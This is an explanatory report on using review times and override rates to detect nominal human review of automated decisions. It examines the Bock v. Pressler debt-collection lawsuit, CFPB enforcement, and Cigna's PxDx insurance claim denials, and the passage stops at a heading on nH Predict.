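# Review times and override rates as evidence of rubber-stamp review

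## What review times and override rates measure

Suppose an official in a benefits office confirms decisions that a computer system has already made. In an eight-hour day, she gets through 400 of them and changes two. Her employer tells applicants that a person checks every decision.

Public bodies and companies say that a person reviews the decisions of automated systems that refuse insurance claims, rank job applicants or score people for risk. Whether this is true matters because people can lose money or liberty through a mistake that nobody looked for, and in some countries they have extra rights when a machine has decided alone. Outsiders can seldom watch the reviewer work, so journalists, auditors, litigants and regulators tend to rely on how long she spends on each case and how often she disagrees with the system.

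### The terms

Review time is the time between a reviewer opening a case and deciding it. Throughput is the number of cases a reviewer decides in a given period (400 a day for the official). A review log is the system's record of who opened a case, when, and what they decided. The override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer changes the system's output (here 2 in 400, or 0.5%), and the agreement rate is the share in which the reviewer leaves it unchanged (99.5%).

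People usually collect these figures because they suspect a nominal, or rubber-stamp, review, meaning one that exists on paper but could not have changed the outcome. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, applies a stricter test. In its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), oversight is "meaningful" only if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. A review can fail this test without being nominal, since a reviewer who has the power to change decisions may make them worse. Review times and override rates are mainly evidence of whether a review is nominal.

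One reviewer can assess some cases properly and rubber-stamp others. *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a hiring manager whose software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager looks properly at the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated decisions and says that other candidates in the same process may have had real human involvement. That manager's average review time and overall override rate would both combine the two groups.

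### Where a seconds-per-case figure comes from

The most direct source of review times is a log of when a file was open. In a New Jersey lawsuit against a debt-collection law firm, computer records showed that a lawyer had one debtor's file on screen for four seconds before approving the claim against the debtor, according to the judge's opinion in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (McNulty, 2014). Timestamps can also cover a whole court system. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, 2025) used Utah's electronic warrant records to calculate that judges took a median of three minutes to review a search warrant application.

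A log records how long a file was open, which only approximates how long the reviewer studied it. The file may stay open while she answers the phone. She may also have read the papers elsewhere beforehand, in which case the log understates her work.

Without a log of review times, an investigator can calculate the maximum average time per case by dividing the hours worked by the number of cases decided. An official who decides 400 cases in an eight-hour day (28,800 seconds) spends an average of at most 72 seconds on each. Lunch, meetings and slow software reduce the time available, and if only six hours go to reviewing, the maximum average drops to 54 seconds. The calculation assumes that the investigator knows the hours, that the official works alone and that she takes cases one at a time.

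An upper limit on the average review time still allows longer reviews of some files. The official could have spent ten minutes each on as many as 48 files, but that would have left no time for the other 352.

The time spent on a particular case may be far below the ceiling calculated by dividing the working day by the number of cases. The lawyer in the New Jersey case reviewed 673 complaints on the day in question. Over an eight-hour day, that allows about 43 seconds for each, more than ten times what the log recorded for the file at issue. A high ceiling therefore doesn't show that a particular case was properly reviewed. But a low ceiling can be strong evidence of inadequate review, even without a log, because it may fall below the shortest time in which anyone could do the task. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a page by Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD,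 gives the example of a person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, and who would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute.

How much time a proper review takes depends on the task. The EDPS points out that an operator needs less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows a driving offence. A reviewer can easily compare two dates of birth in 72 seconds, but can't properly assess a disputed medical history in that time.

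The remaining source of review times is people's memory. ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, quoted a former doctor at the insurer Cigna on how company doctors signed off on refusals in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." That is 0.2 seconds per claim, while company documents obtained by ProPublica gave an average of 1.2 seconds. The sixfold gap suggests that remembered times can be imprecise, although both times are too short to open a patient's file.

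People also tend to remember extremes. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, repeats an account of military officers approving a targeting system's outputs in "as little as twenty seconds". That is the bottom of a range, and the average could be much higher. But a witness can describe what the reviewer did with the time, which a log normally doesn't record. In this account, the officers used the time mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic of the target.

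Figures from all these sources change slightly when people repeat them. KSL NewsRadio (2026) reported Utah's three minutes as an average, but de Figueiredo gives it as a median, meaning half the reviews took longer and half took less time. A few very long reviews would raise the average well above the median, so a logged median is not directly comparable to an upper limit on the average calculated by division.

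### What an override rate leaves out

An override rate depends on when the counting stops. De Figueiredo found that Utah judges approved over 93% of warrant applications on first submission and 98% eventually. The same records therefore give a rejection rate of nearly 7% if counting stops at the first submission, or 2% if it continues to the final outcome.

A reviewer who agrees with a system may have followed it, or she may have reached the same answer herself. For this reason, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) criticizes studies that use agreement as a measure of reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise states that nobody can infer reliance when a person's initial decision already matches the AI's advice.

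Experimenters get round this by asking for the person's own answer first. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures side by side:

- agreement fraction = decisions that match the system's ÷ all decisions
- switch fraction = decisions in which the person switched to the system's answer ÷ decisions in which the two disagreed at first

Suppose two reviewers each handle 100 cases. The first reaches the system's answer unaided in 95 cases and keeps her own answer in the other five. The second reaches the system's answer unaided in 60 cases and switches to it in 35 of the other 40. Both have an agreement fraction of 95%, but the switch fraction is zero for the first reviewer and 88% for the second.

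The benefits official's log can't be used to tell these two people apart, because she sees the system's answer as soon as she opens a case and never records her own. The EDPS suggests that auditors ask whether operators should commit to a judgement before they see the system's output.

A high override rate does not prove that a reviewer is doing the job well. An official who changed 40 out of 400 decisions a day at random would have an override rate of 10% and do a lot of damage. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking correction rates and review times, but adds that a high number of corrections does not necessarily mean good oversight and that somebody also has to read cases. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats a constant need for human correction as a sign that the system is unfit for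 use.

### When a number counts as evidence

US federal courts have a modest test for whether evidence is relevant. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence* (2011), it must have "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" than it would be otherwise. Applied to review statistics, this means that a number is evidence of nominal review only if it is more likely to turn up when the review is nominal than when it is real. The likelihood ratio expresses how much more likely. It is the probability of the number if the review is nominal, divided by its probability if the review is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the formula for using it:

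posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Prior odds are the odds a person would give before seeing the number. Posterior odds are the odds they should give afterwards, and they equal the prior odds when the likelihood ratio is one.

The official changed two of 400 decisions in a day; the other figures in this example are invented. An auditor rechecks a sample of the system's decisions and finds a detectable error in 2% of them, meaning a wrong output that a competent reviewer could recognise from the information available at the time. The day's 400 decisions would then contain about eight such errors. A reviewer who reads the files and catches three-quarters of the errors will change about six decisions a day. If the errors fall at random, she will change two or fewer on only about 6% of days. A nominal reviewer changes a decision only when something outside the review forces her to,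 such as an angry phone call. If that happens once a day on average, she will change two or fewer on about 92% of days. The likelihood ratio in favour of nominal review is therefore 0.92 ÷ 0.06, or about 15.

An auditor who started at even odds should now think nominal review 15 times as likely as real review. One who had good reason to trust the office, and started at ten to one in favour of real review, should end at 1.5 to one against it, which supports only mild suspicion. The 6% is the chance of seeing so few changes if the official was doing her job, not the chance that she was doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls confusing the two the prosecutor's fallacy.

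The result depends heavily on the 2% error rate. If the auditor had found detectable errors in only 0.5% of decisions, a careful reviewer would change an average of 1.5 a day, and would change two or fewer on about 81% of days. The ratio would fall from 15 to 1.1, making the same two changes in 400 nearly worthless as evidence. More days of data wouldn't correct a bad estimate of the error rate. Multiplying the ratios for five days like this one gives 15⁵, or over 750,000, but each 15 depends on the same 2% estimate.

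Organisations suspected of rubber-stamping often explain a low override rate by saying that the system is usually right and leaves a careful reviewer little to change, or explain short review times by saying that the cases are easy enough for a careful reviewer to decide in a few seconds. Either explanation, if true, makes the suspicious figure more likely under real review and so lowers the likelihood ratio towards one. But the explanation needs evidence, and the organisation is usually best placed to check the system's error rate and the difficulty of the cases.

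### Who uses the numbers, and for what

Journalists use review times and override rates to expose a practice. The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* (2018) used warrant-review times years before de Figueiredo's study. A newspaper only has to show that the official description of the review is doubtful, and put that to someone who can ask for more information. It doesn't have to prove that any particular decision was wrong. When ProPublica described Cigna's process to Maryland's insurance regulator, the regulator replied that it raised "some red flags".

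Auditors want to know whether a safeguard works, and they have better access. The EDPS self-assessment checklist for EU institutions suggests tracking how often operators override the system alongside how many errors they detect, measuring their average reaction time, and capping the workload for each shift. In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the ICO asks organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers supply deliberately misleading information to see whether the human reviewer's input is meaningful. Such tests address the weakness in the worked example above, because the testers know there was a mistake to catch.

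A review time can support a claim in court that someone misrepresented their work. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission filed a joint brief about the New Jersey law firm. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC file joint amicus brief in FDCPA case* (2015) quotes the brief's argument: "Under any conceivable standard, four seconds is not enough" for a lawyer to form a professional judgement.

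The review time for a litigant's own file helps their case more than an average over thousands of files. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known puzzle in legal theory about this kind of evidence. A bus runs a woman down, and one company owns 80% of the buses in town. Most people feel that the 80% alone should not win her a case against that company, even though civil courts require only a probability above one half. The benefits official's average of 72 seconds has a similar weakness as evidence for any one applicant, whose file may have been among the few she read carefully.

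Regulators may also need review times and override rates to decide whether a rule applies. UK data-protection law counts a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and gives the people affected by such decisions extra safeguards. Under the 2018 European guidelines, which the AEPD quotes, an organisation cannot escape the equivalent EU rule by "fabricating human involvement". Most of the employers in the ICO's recruitment study believed that their software only supported decisions that people made, but the ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that they were using the software to make the decisions. The AEPD's list of things to assess covers the reviewer's authority, training and independence, as well as the time available for each decision, but sets no minimum time.

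## Debt-collection lawsuits approved in four seconds

The New Jersey lawsuit over a four-second review began with Daniel Bock's credit-card debt to HSBC Bank Nevada. The bank sold his account, and Midland Funding, a large buyer of unpaid debts, later acquired it and hired the law firm Pressler and Pressler to collect $8,021.57. The firm wrote to Bock in September 2011. He didn't reply, and the next month it sued him in a state court. Bock answered without a lawyer, asked for evidence of the bill, and eventually settled for $3,000.

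Before settling, Bock also sued the law firm in federal court. He claimed that a lawyer had signed the complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit) without properly reviewing it, and that this misled him. He did not claim that the firm had sued the wrong person or asked for the wrong amount. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bans debt collectors from misleading people, including by falsely implying that a communication comes from a lawyer. Bock could therefore win by proving that nobody had done the review, even if every figure in the complaint was right.

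### How the firm prepared its lawsuits

Midland sent the firm basic data on each debtor, such as the name, address, balance, interest rate and dates of recent payments. Non-lawyer staff checked that nothing was missing. An outside contractor's software then screened out people who were dead, bankrupt or without a verifiable address. A second program, run by the firm, repeated much of this screening and looked for people who had paid or had hired a lawyer. Everyone left got a collection letter. If a debtor didn't pay within 35 days, two more teams of non-lawyers checked details such as the time limit for suing and the right county for the lawsuit. They then filled in a standard complaint form and put it in a queue.

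One lawyer, Ralph Gulko, approved all the firm's New Jersey complaints. One of his two monitors showed the draft, and the other showed a summary of the client's data and any warnings from the earlier checks. If the draft matched the summary and there were no warnings, he typed "GD", for "good", which added his electronic signature and sent the complaint for filing. The firm admitted that he looked at nothing else unless something seemed unusual or incomplete.

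Nobody at the firm had seen Bock's card agreement or the documents that supposedly transferred his debt to Midland, although the complaint began by alleging that Midland owned the account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supported Bock on appeal. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and Federal Trade Commission* (2015) also points out that nothing in the record suggested anyone had checked whether the amounts in the client's spreadsheet were right. Such a check matters with purchased debts because sellers generally disclaim the accuracy of the data and buyers rarely receive the underlying documents.

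### What the log added to the daily count

Gulko went through 673 complaints that day, approving 663 and rejecting 10 (1.5%). Without the log, Bock would have had a weak case. If Gulko worked eight hours, which the court's opinion doesn't confirm, he had an average of about 43 seconds per complaint. The allegations and demand against Bock run to about 70 words, which he could have read in 18 seconds at four words a second, leaving 25 seconds to compare the figures. The firm could then plausibly have argued that he read every complaint with care. But the log recorded four seconds, in which he could have read about 16 words.

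Bock at first relied only on volume, alleging that Gulko signed so many complaints that he was most unlikely to have read this one. Kevin McNulty, the federal judge, mentions a 2013 Maryland case in which the claimant noted that one lawyer was counsel of record in about 11,668 other collection cases. The judge there dismissed the claim because it lacked enough detail about what the lawyer had done or how the firm reviewed its cases. Bock could provide those details because the firm's computers had timed the review and Gulko confirmed the figures in a sworn statement. He was also suing a private firm, whereas courts are reluctant to examine how public officials reached their decisions.

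Gulko had not studied the papers beforehand either, since no lawyer at the firm had been involved in Bock's case before Gulko opened the file. McNulty wrote that he might have given the four seconds less weight if Gulko had learned about the card agreement or the transfer in some other way.

The four seconds apply only to Bock's file, and McNulty's opinion gives no times for the other 672. At four seconds each, Gulko would have finished the day's queue in 45 minutes.

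The ten rejections show that Gulko could stop a lawsuit, so his review was not nominal for every kind of problem. But he was looking for mismatches between the screens and for warnings that staff or software had already raised. If Midland did not own a debt, neither screen would have shown it, and he would have approved the complaint however long he looked. A rejection rate of 1.5%, or even 10%, therefore could not be used to estimate how many complaints had that defect. McNulty recorded the ten rejections but did not rely on them.

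### The "meaningful attorney involvement" doctrine

Courts had developed the relevant law in disputes over collection letters. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a debt collector sent about a million letters a year on behalf of a magazine publisher, each with a copy of a lawyer's signature. The lawyer had approved the form letter and the computer procedure but did not look at individual files. A federal appeals court held that the letters were misleading because a signature implies that the lawyer has formed an opinion about that debtor's case. Courts came to call the review a signature implies "meaningful attorney involvement".

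The lawyer in *Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002) looked at nearly every account, for perhaps a few seconds each, after software had checked for bankruptcies and other obstacles. He also lost. The appeals court said that the brevity of his review "lays bare its cursory nature", and objected that he had looked for errors in the client's data without judging for himself whether the debt was valid.

*Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz* (2009) extended the doctrine from letters to lawsuits. The dispute was over a department-store charge account. An appeals court had earlier declined to set a minimum amount of review, but after a trial, Judge Roslynn Mauskopf ruled that the lawyer who signed the complaint should at least have read the card agreement and the store's own collection files. Without the agreement, he could not know which state's law applied. She also held that he could not rely on someone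 else's earlier review, even another lawyer's.

Mauskopf also gave weight to volume, noting that the lawyer and his partner had handled at least 211 collection letters on one day. Working eight hours, the two could have spent an average of about four and a half minutes on each letter, far more than Gulko's 43 seconds. That didn't help the firm, because the lawyer had signed without opening the debtor's file.

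McNulty adopted a less detailed rule in *Bock*. To avoid misleading the debtor, a lawyer who signs a complaint must first have:

1. drafted the complaint or carefully reviewed it; and
2. made a reasonable inquiry, sufficient for a good-faith belief that the facts and the law support the claim.

McNulty took these requirements largely from New Jersey's court rules, under which a lawyer's signature certifies that the lawyer has read the document and made reasonable inquiries. He found that Gulko had done neither. He concluded that Gulko had only glanced back and forth between his monitors to match names and amounts, and that even if Gulko had "somehow managed" to read the complaint carefully in four seconds, he had made no inquiry into Midland's claim.

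The log settled only the first part. McNulty treated the four seconds as proof that no inquiry had taken place, but he also had undisputed evidence that nobody had read the card agreement or the transfer documents. By his reasoning, a lawyer who spent ten minutes comparing the same two screens would pass the first part and fail the second.

### The firm's defence

Pressler described its standardised method as its "secret sauce" in a competitive business. It argued that consumer debt cases are simple and that forms and computers are good enough for them. Both arguments had some truth. The complaint was one page long, and the screening had removed many unsuitable cases before Gulko saw them, which could explain why he rejected so few.

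McNulty accepted that there was nothing wrong with automation. He objected that the screening covered basic personal data and obstacles such as bankruptcy, so it could not replace checks that neither a person nor a computer had made. The CFPB and FTC similarly maintained that a lawyer may rely on automated processes but must still make the final professional judgement that suing is appropriate.

The firm also said that nothing in the complaint was false. McNulty called this a red herring, because the misrepresentation was the implied claim that a lawyer had reviewed the case. That answer is legally sound, but it limits what the case can prove, because nobody measured how often the firm sued people who owed nothing or asked for the wrong amount. Bock did not deny owing the money.

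A better argument for the firm was that a court protects the person being sued, since it can dismiss a bad claim however carelessly a lawyer approved it. McNulty thought the policy arguments on this side "by no means frivolous", but held that the wording of the Act was too broad to exclude lawsuits. The argument is also weak in practice. In a separate investigation, the CFPB found that Pressler won the vast majority of its lawsuits by default because consumers did not defend themselves. In a default case, no opposing lawyer checks for mistakes, and the lawyer who signs the complaint may be the only one who considers whether the claim is sound.

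### The appeal and its outcome

McNulty ruled for Bock in June 2014 without a trial because the facts were virtually undisputed. The two sides agreed on damages of $1,000, the most the Act allows a person who has not proved a financial loss. Pressler appealed.

While the appeal was pending, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) that a person can sue in federal court over a breach of a statute only if they have suffered a concrete harm. The appeals court therefore sent Bock's case back so that McNulty could decide whether Bock met this requirement. The appeals court did not rule on the four-second review in its opinion, *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler LLP* (Rendell, 2016).

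Pressler now argued that a poor review could have harmed only its client, which might not have got the legal work it paid for. McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, disagreed and restored the judgment. He held that the consumer has no right to a lawyer's review but has a right to "truthful information about whether such review has occurred". Someone who wrongly believes that a lawyer has judged the claim sound may pay for a lawyer of their own, or accept a bad settlement because they can't afford one.

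The firm asked McNulty to reconsider and submitted a report from a law professor who believed that Gulko had met the ethical standards for signing a court document. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Court Rejects Debt Collector's Bid For Second Bite At The Apple* (2017), McNulty refused, reasoning that the case depended on what the firm had implied to Bock, not on professional ethics. Bock kept his $1,000 judgment, and the appeals court did not decide whether a four-second review was enough.

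If the wrong is giving a false impression of how much a lawyer reviewed, a firm can avoid it by doing more review or by not implying that the review took place. Pressler's first letter to Bock tried the second approach by saying that no lawyer had personally reviewed his account. That option is hardly available for a lawsuit in New Jersey, where only a lawyer can file a complaint for a creditor and the lawyer's signature certifies a reasonable inquiry.

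### Supervising the process instead of reviewing each case

The CFPB lost a similar case in Ohio against a firm whose lawyers spent no time on individual accounts before demand letters went out. According to Nugent (2018), in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A*, the firm sent 4.2 million of these letters between July 2011 and October 2017, with the words "Attorneys at Law" under its name. The firm conceded that it did not require a lawyer to review each account first, and that its lawyers formed no judgement about whether a particular debt was valid.

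Its lawyers had instead designed and supervised the process. They vetted the creditors who wanted to hire the firm and obtained warranties that the debts were valid. They examined samples of account documents and set the criteria that contractors' software used to remove people who should not get a letter. They wrote the letter templates, trained the staff and enforced the firm's procedures. The judge, Donald Nugent, held that this made them "meaningfully and substantially involved" in collecting the debts. He said that there was no fixed test and that a court had to look at all the circumstances.

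The evidence about what readers of the letter believed was less favourable to the firm. A marketing professor called by the CFPB showed versions of it to 634 people. Of those who saw the real letter, 40% thought that a lawyer had reviewed the account, compared with 20% of those whose version said "collection services" instead of "Attorneys at Law". An advisory jury, whose findings did not bind the judge, decided that the letter was misleading but that the CFPB had not proved a lack of meaningful involvement. Nugent accepted only the second finding. He did not find the professor credible, and objected that the survey never defined "reviewed". The professor had not conducted the interviews, but testified that he was "meaningfully involved" because he supervised the people who did.

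Nugent gave a second reason for ruling against the CFPB. Even if the letters had misrepresented the lawyers' role, he saw no evidence that the references to lawyers had influenced anyone's decision to pay. The firm's training manuals were some evidence that they had, because they stated that certain consumers may have prioritized these debts because a law firm is better placed to sue.

The two results are partly compatible. Gulko signed a court document that carried a certificate of inquiry, while the Ohio letters had only the firm's name at the bottom and did not mention legal action. Weltman also required a lawyer to review a consumer's account before the firm sued, so its victory doesn't show that supervision would have been enough for a lawsuit. Weltman's process was also better than Pressler's, because its lawyers sampled the underlying documents.

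*Clomon* is harder to reconcile with the Ohio ruling. The lawyer there had also approved the letter and the procedure, and the court held that this was not enough. The *Clomon* letter differed in carrying an individual lawyer's signature, but that does not fully explain Nugent's reasoning. He asked whether lawyers were involved in the debt-collection process as a whole, whereas the earlier courts had asked whether a lawyer had considered the particular debtor. A firm with a review time of zero fails the earlier courts' test but could still pass Nugent's.

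Supervision and individual review also catch different mistakes. A lawyer who samples a creditor's accounts has a good chance of noticing that its system failed to record a whole month of payments. But a sample will almost certainly miss a single payment that a clerk credited to the wrong person, so someone has to check the payer's account. When a firm sends a letter, the debtor can do that check. Weltman's letters gave people 30 days to dispute the debt and promised to obtain verification if they did. A mistake in a lawsuit can lead to a default judgment, which gives a lawyer a stronger reason to check each case before filing.

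### What the CFPB required

In April 2016, while Bock's appeal was pending, the CFPB settled with Pressler over hundreds of thousands of other lawsuits. The CFPB found that the firm's lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on each case, and sometimes less than 30 seconds. It imposed a $1 million penalty on the firm and two partners. It also barred them from suing, or threatening to sue, unless they had obtained and reviewed documents showing that the particular debt was accurate and enforceable. The firm had to keep electronic records to show that it was complying. The CFPB did not mention a minimum review time in its announcement.

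A requirement to review documents addresses the lack of inquiry in Bock's case. An inspector can check whether the documents were on file, but it is harder to check whether anyone read them, so the time a lawyer had them open would still be useful evidence.

Pressler complained in a statement carried by insideARM, a trade publication for debt collectors, that the CFPB had not yet issued relevant rules and that the industry faced "unestablished and ambiguous standards". The CFPB had asked for comments on debt-collection litigation in 2013 and later published an outline of proposed rules. According to insideARM's *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again for Plaintiff*, the outline dealt with lawsuits mainly in its section on substantiation, meaning the evidence behind a debt. Collection lawyers had already changed their practices in response to the 2016 settlements, according to the same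 article.

The CFPB continued to bring such cases after its defeat in Ohio. Orrick's *District Court issues judgment against debt-collection law firm* (2023) reports a judgment against a New York firm that had allegedly filed over 99,000 lawsuits between 2014 and 2016 after a "cursory and deficient review of account files". Both sides had agreed to the judgment, so the court did not have to decide how much review would have been enough.

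## Health-insurance denials at Cigna and UnitedHealth

In many US states, a health insurer may not deny a claim on medical grounds until one of its doctors, known as a medical director, has reviewed it. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing one denial could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse screens the claim before the doctor decides. Many routine tests cost no more than that, so Cigna used to pay for some of them without checking. Over a decade ago, it introduced a much cheaper review process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

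### How PxDx works

A medical bill carries codes for the procedure and the diagnosis. Cigna lists the diagnoses for which it considers each procedure medically necessary, and software checks the bill against that list. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, who signs a whole batch of denials electronically. Former Cigna doctors said they did this without seeing any patient records. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the system, told ProPublica, "The PXDX stuff is not reviewed by a doc or nurse".

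A 2014 company presentation supports this account. Cigna was then paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system and was considering adding the test to PxDx. Officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A review costing a few hundred dollars would have used up the whole saving. The plan made financial sense only if the doctor's part cost almost nothing, which is good evidence, independent of measured review times, that Cigna expected its doctors to do very little review.

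### What an average of 1.2 seconds means

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed internal Cigna records and found that, over two months of 2022, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for one doctor.

The records also included totals for individual doctors, which allow a separate calculation. The table assumes each doctor worked 320 hours in the two months (40 eight-hour days).

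| PxDx denials by one doctor | Maximum average time, if the doctor did nothing else | Total time at 1.2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 121,000 | 9.5 seconds | 40 hours |
| 80,000 | 14.4 seconds | 27 hours |
| 63,000 | 18.3 seconds | 21 hours |

The busiest doctor's total would allow about 9.5 seconds per file, roughly eight times the reported average of 1.2 seconds. Nobody can open and read a medical record in that time, whereas the debt-collection lawyer's 43 seconds per complaint were at least enough to read one page. The doctor's total is therefore strong evidence that she didn't read most of the files, even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong. For comparison, ProPublica cites testimony from a court case involving another insurer, Aetna, that a medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year, which allows 12 minutes per case over 2,000 working hours.

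The average of 1.2 seconds per claim is total time divided by the number of claims, so it does not show how long a doctor looked at each one. If she signs 50 claims at once, the average implies that she spent a minute on the batch. In that minute, she may have scanned 50 lines on a screen, studied one claim and ignored the other 49, or waited for the page to load. A log can separate long reviews from short ones when a reviewer takes cases one at a time, but a batch has only one start and one finish.

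Reviewing claims in a batch can also be sensible. If all 50 claims are for vitamin D tests and carry the same unlisted diagnosis code, a doctor who knows the subject might need only a minute to decide whether that diagnosis justifies the test. But she would be checking Cigna's rule and would learn nothing about the 50 patients. It would be more useful to know how often doctors opened a file or removed a claim from a batch, but ProPublica's report and Cigna's reply give neither figure.

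### Would a longer review have changed the outcome?

Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software that matches codes for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screenings. The company said the check doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment. It added that most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in its network should not bill them for a refused claim. On a separate page of rebuttals, Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx.

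Most of this concerns how much harm a wrong denial does. The 94% payment rate is not evidence of real review either, because the software approves those claims without a doctor. Cigna hasn't published the doctors' override rate, which would be the share of mismatched claims they decided to pay. A 94% payment rate is also compatible with a very large number of denials. If Cigna denied the other 6%, 300,000 denials would mean the system had processed about five million claims.

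Cigna's stronger defence is that these claims need only a comparison of codes. Its critics' best-known example partly supports this. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. Ronald Hirsch, a physician who specialises in hospital billing rules, defended the refusal in RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*. He pointed out that ProPublica had not reported which diagnosis code van Terheyden's doctor submitted. If the code was not on Cigna's list, a medical director who followed the policy would have refused the claim however long she looked at it.

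When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor considered his records and upheld the denial because they showed no previous vitamin D deficiency. Van Terheyden reasonably wondered how he could have documented a deficiency without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer overruled Cigna. Hirsch objects that this reviewer justified the test by its result, which nobody knew when van Terheyden's doctor ordered it. If Cigna made a mistake here, it was probably in the coverage rule, and a doctor wouldn't correct that by applying the rule more slowly.

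Other mistakes would be easier to catch, such as when a clinic enters the wrong diagnosis code for a patient whose actual condition is on the list. A medical director who read the patient's record could notice the error, but one who saw only the codes could not, even with an hour for each claim. Cigna says that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code and get paid automatically. The share of denials that end this way would give a rough idea of how many outcomes a proper review might have changed. Without that figure, the 1.2-second review time shows that the medical directors had no chance to find such errors, but not how many there were.

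### The speed dashboard

Cigna's doctors also review more expensive treatments one case at a time, usually after a nurse has recommended a denial or is unsure. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports the account of Debby Day, who did this work for over 15 years. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly spreadsheet comparing their output. The spreadsheets for early 2022 gave a "handle time" for each kind of task, including four minutes for a prior authorisation (a decision on whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it).

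Each doctor also had a percentage score. Cigna wouldn't explain how it calculated the score, so the journalists worked out a formula:

score = (cases of each type × handle time for that type, added together) ÷ hours worked

The formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the others. A doctor who decided 84 prior authorisations in an eight-hour day would score 70%, since 84 cases at four minutes each come to 336 of the day's 480 minutes. If she spent the whole day on them, she would average 5.7 minutes per case.

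In October 2020, Cigna put Day on a performance plan that required her to raise her score to at least 70%, slightly below the median, and warned that she could lose her job if she failed. Cigna said it does not use the spreadsheet to evaluate doctors, but that managers might use the metric as "one data point" when a doctor is far out of line with her peers. It said the journalists' copy was inaccurate but did not say how.

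Day said that four minutes was the most time a doctor was supposed to take, while Cigna said it was the average time its doctors took. The scores are consistent with both accounts, because a median just above 70% is what one would expect if doctors spent about 70% of their hours on cases and worked at the standard pace, whether that pace was a limit or an average. The 1.2-second average is open to the same doubt, since the spreadsheets also listed PxDx cases and ProPublica did not explain how Cigna had arrived at the figure. If it was a handle time, it could be an allowance set by managers rather than a measurement of what the doctors did.

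Day's account is better evidence than the PxDx figures that extra time can change decisions. She described a nurse who recommended refusing an ultrasound because it was not medically necessary for the neck, when the patient had injured a hip. In another file, a nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's. Day corrected that file and believed the error would otherwise have led to a denial. She found both errors by reading the files. But these are a few memorable cases from a long career, so we can't infer from them how common such errors were. Day said she and others had asked how often appeals overturned the medical directors' decisions, but nobody would tell them.

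Cigna argued that a doctor in a hurry would approve everything, because a denial takes more work. Day and another former medical director said a denial took less work, because nurses supplied wording that a doctor could paste in before moving on to the next case. They said colleagues called this habit "click and close". If they are right, time pressure would push doctors towards agreeing with the nurse. One could test this by comparing denial rates on similar cases between doctors with high and low scores.

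### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. According to Courthouse News, he found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests, and he did not accept that a medical director who merely "pushes the button" satisfies the plan's wording. He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

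Drozd also dismissed three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he agreed with Cigna that they had no standing to complain about PxDx denying their claims. A company's total of 300,000 denials doesn't establish that PxDx handled a particular person's bill, and these three could not show that it had handled theirs.

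The ruling came before any trial, so Drozd did not have to decide whether the 1.2-second figure was accurate or what the doctors did in that time. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary, which is a bigger role than checking for clerical mistakes.

By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages and its witnesses were giving evidence for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut. The plaintiffs were due to ask in October for permission to represent a wider class of patients. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

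### nH Predict and the 1% target

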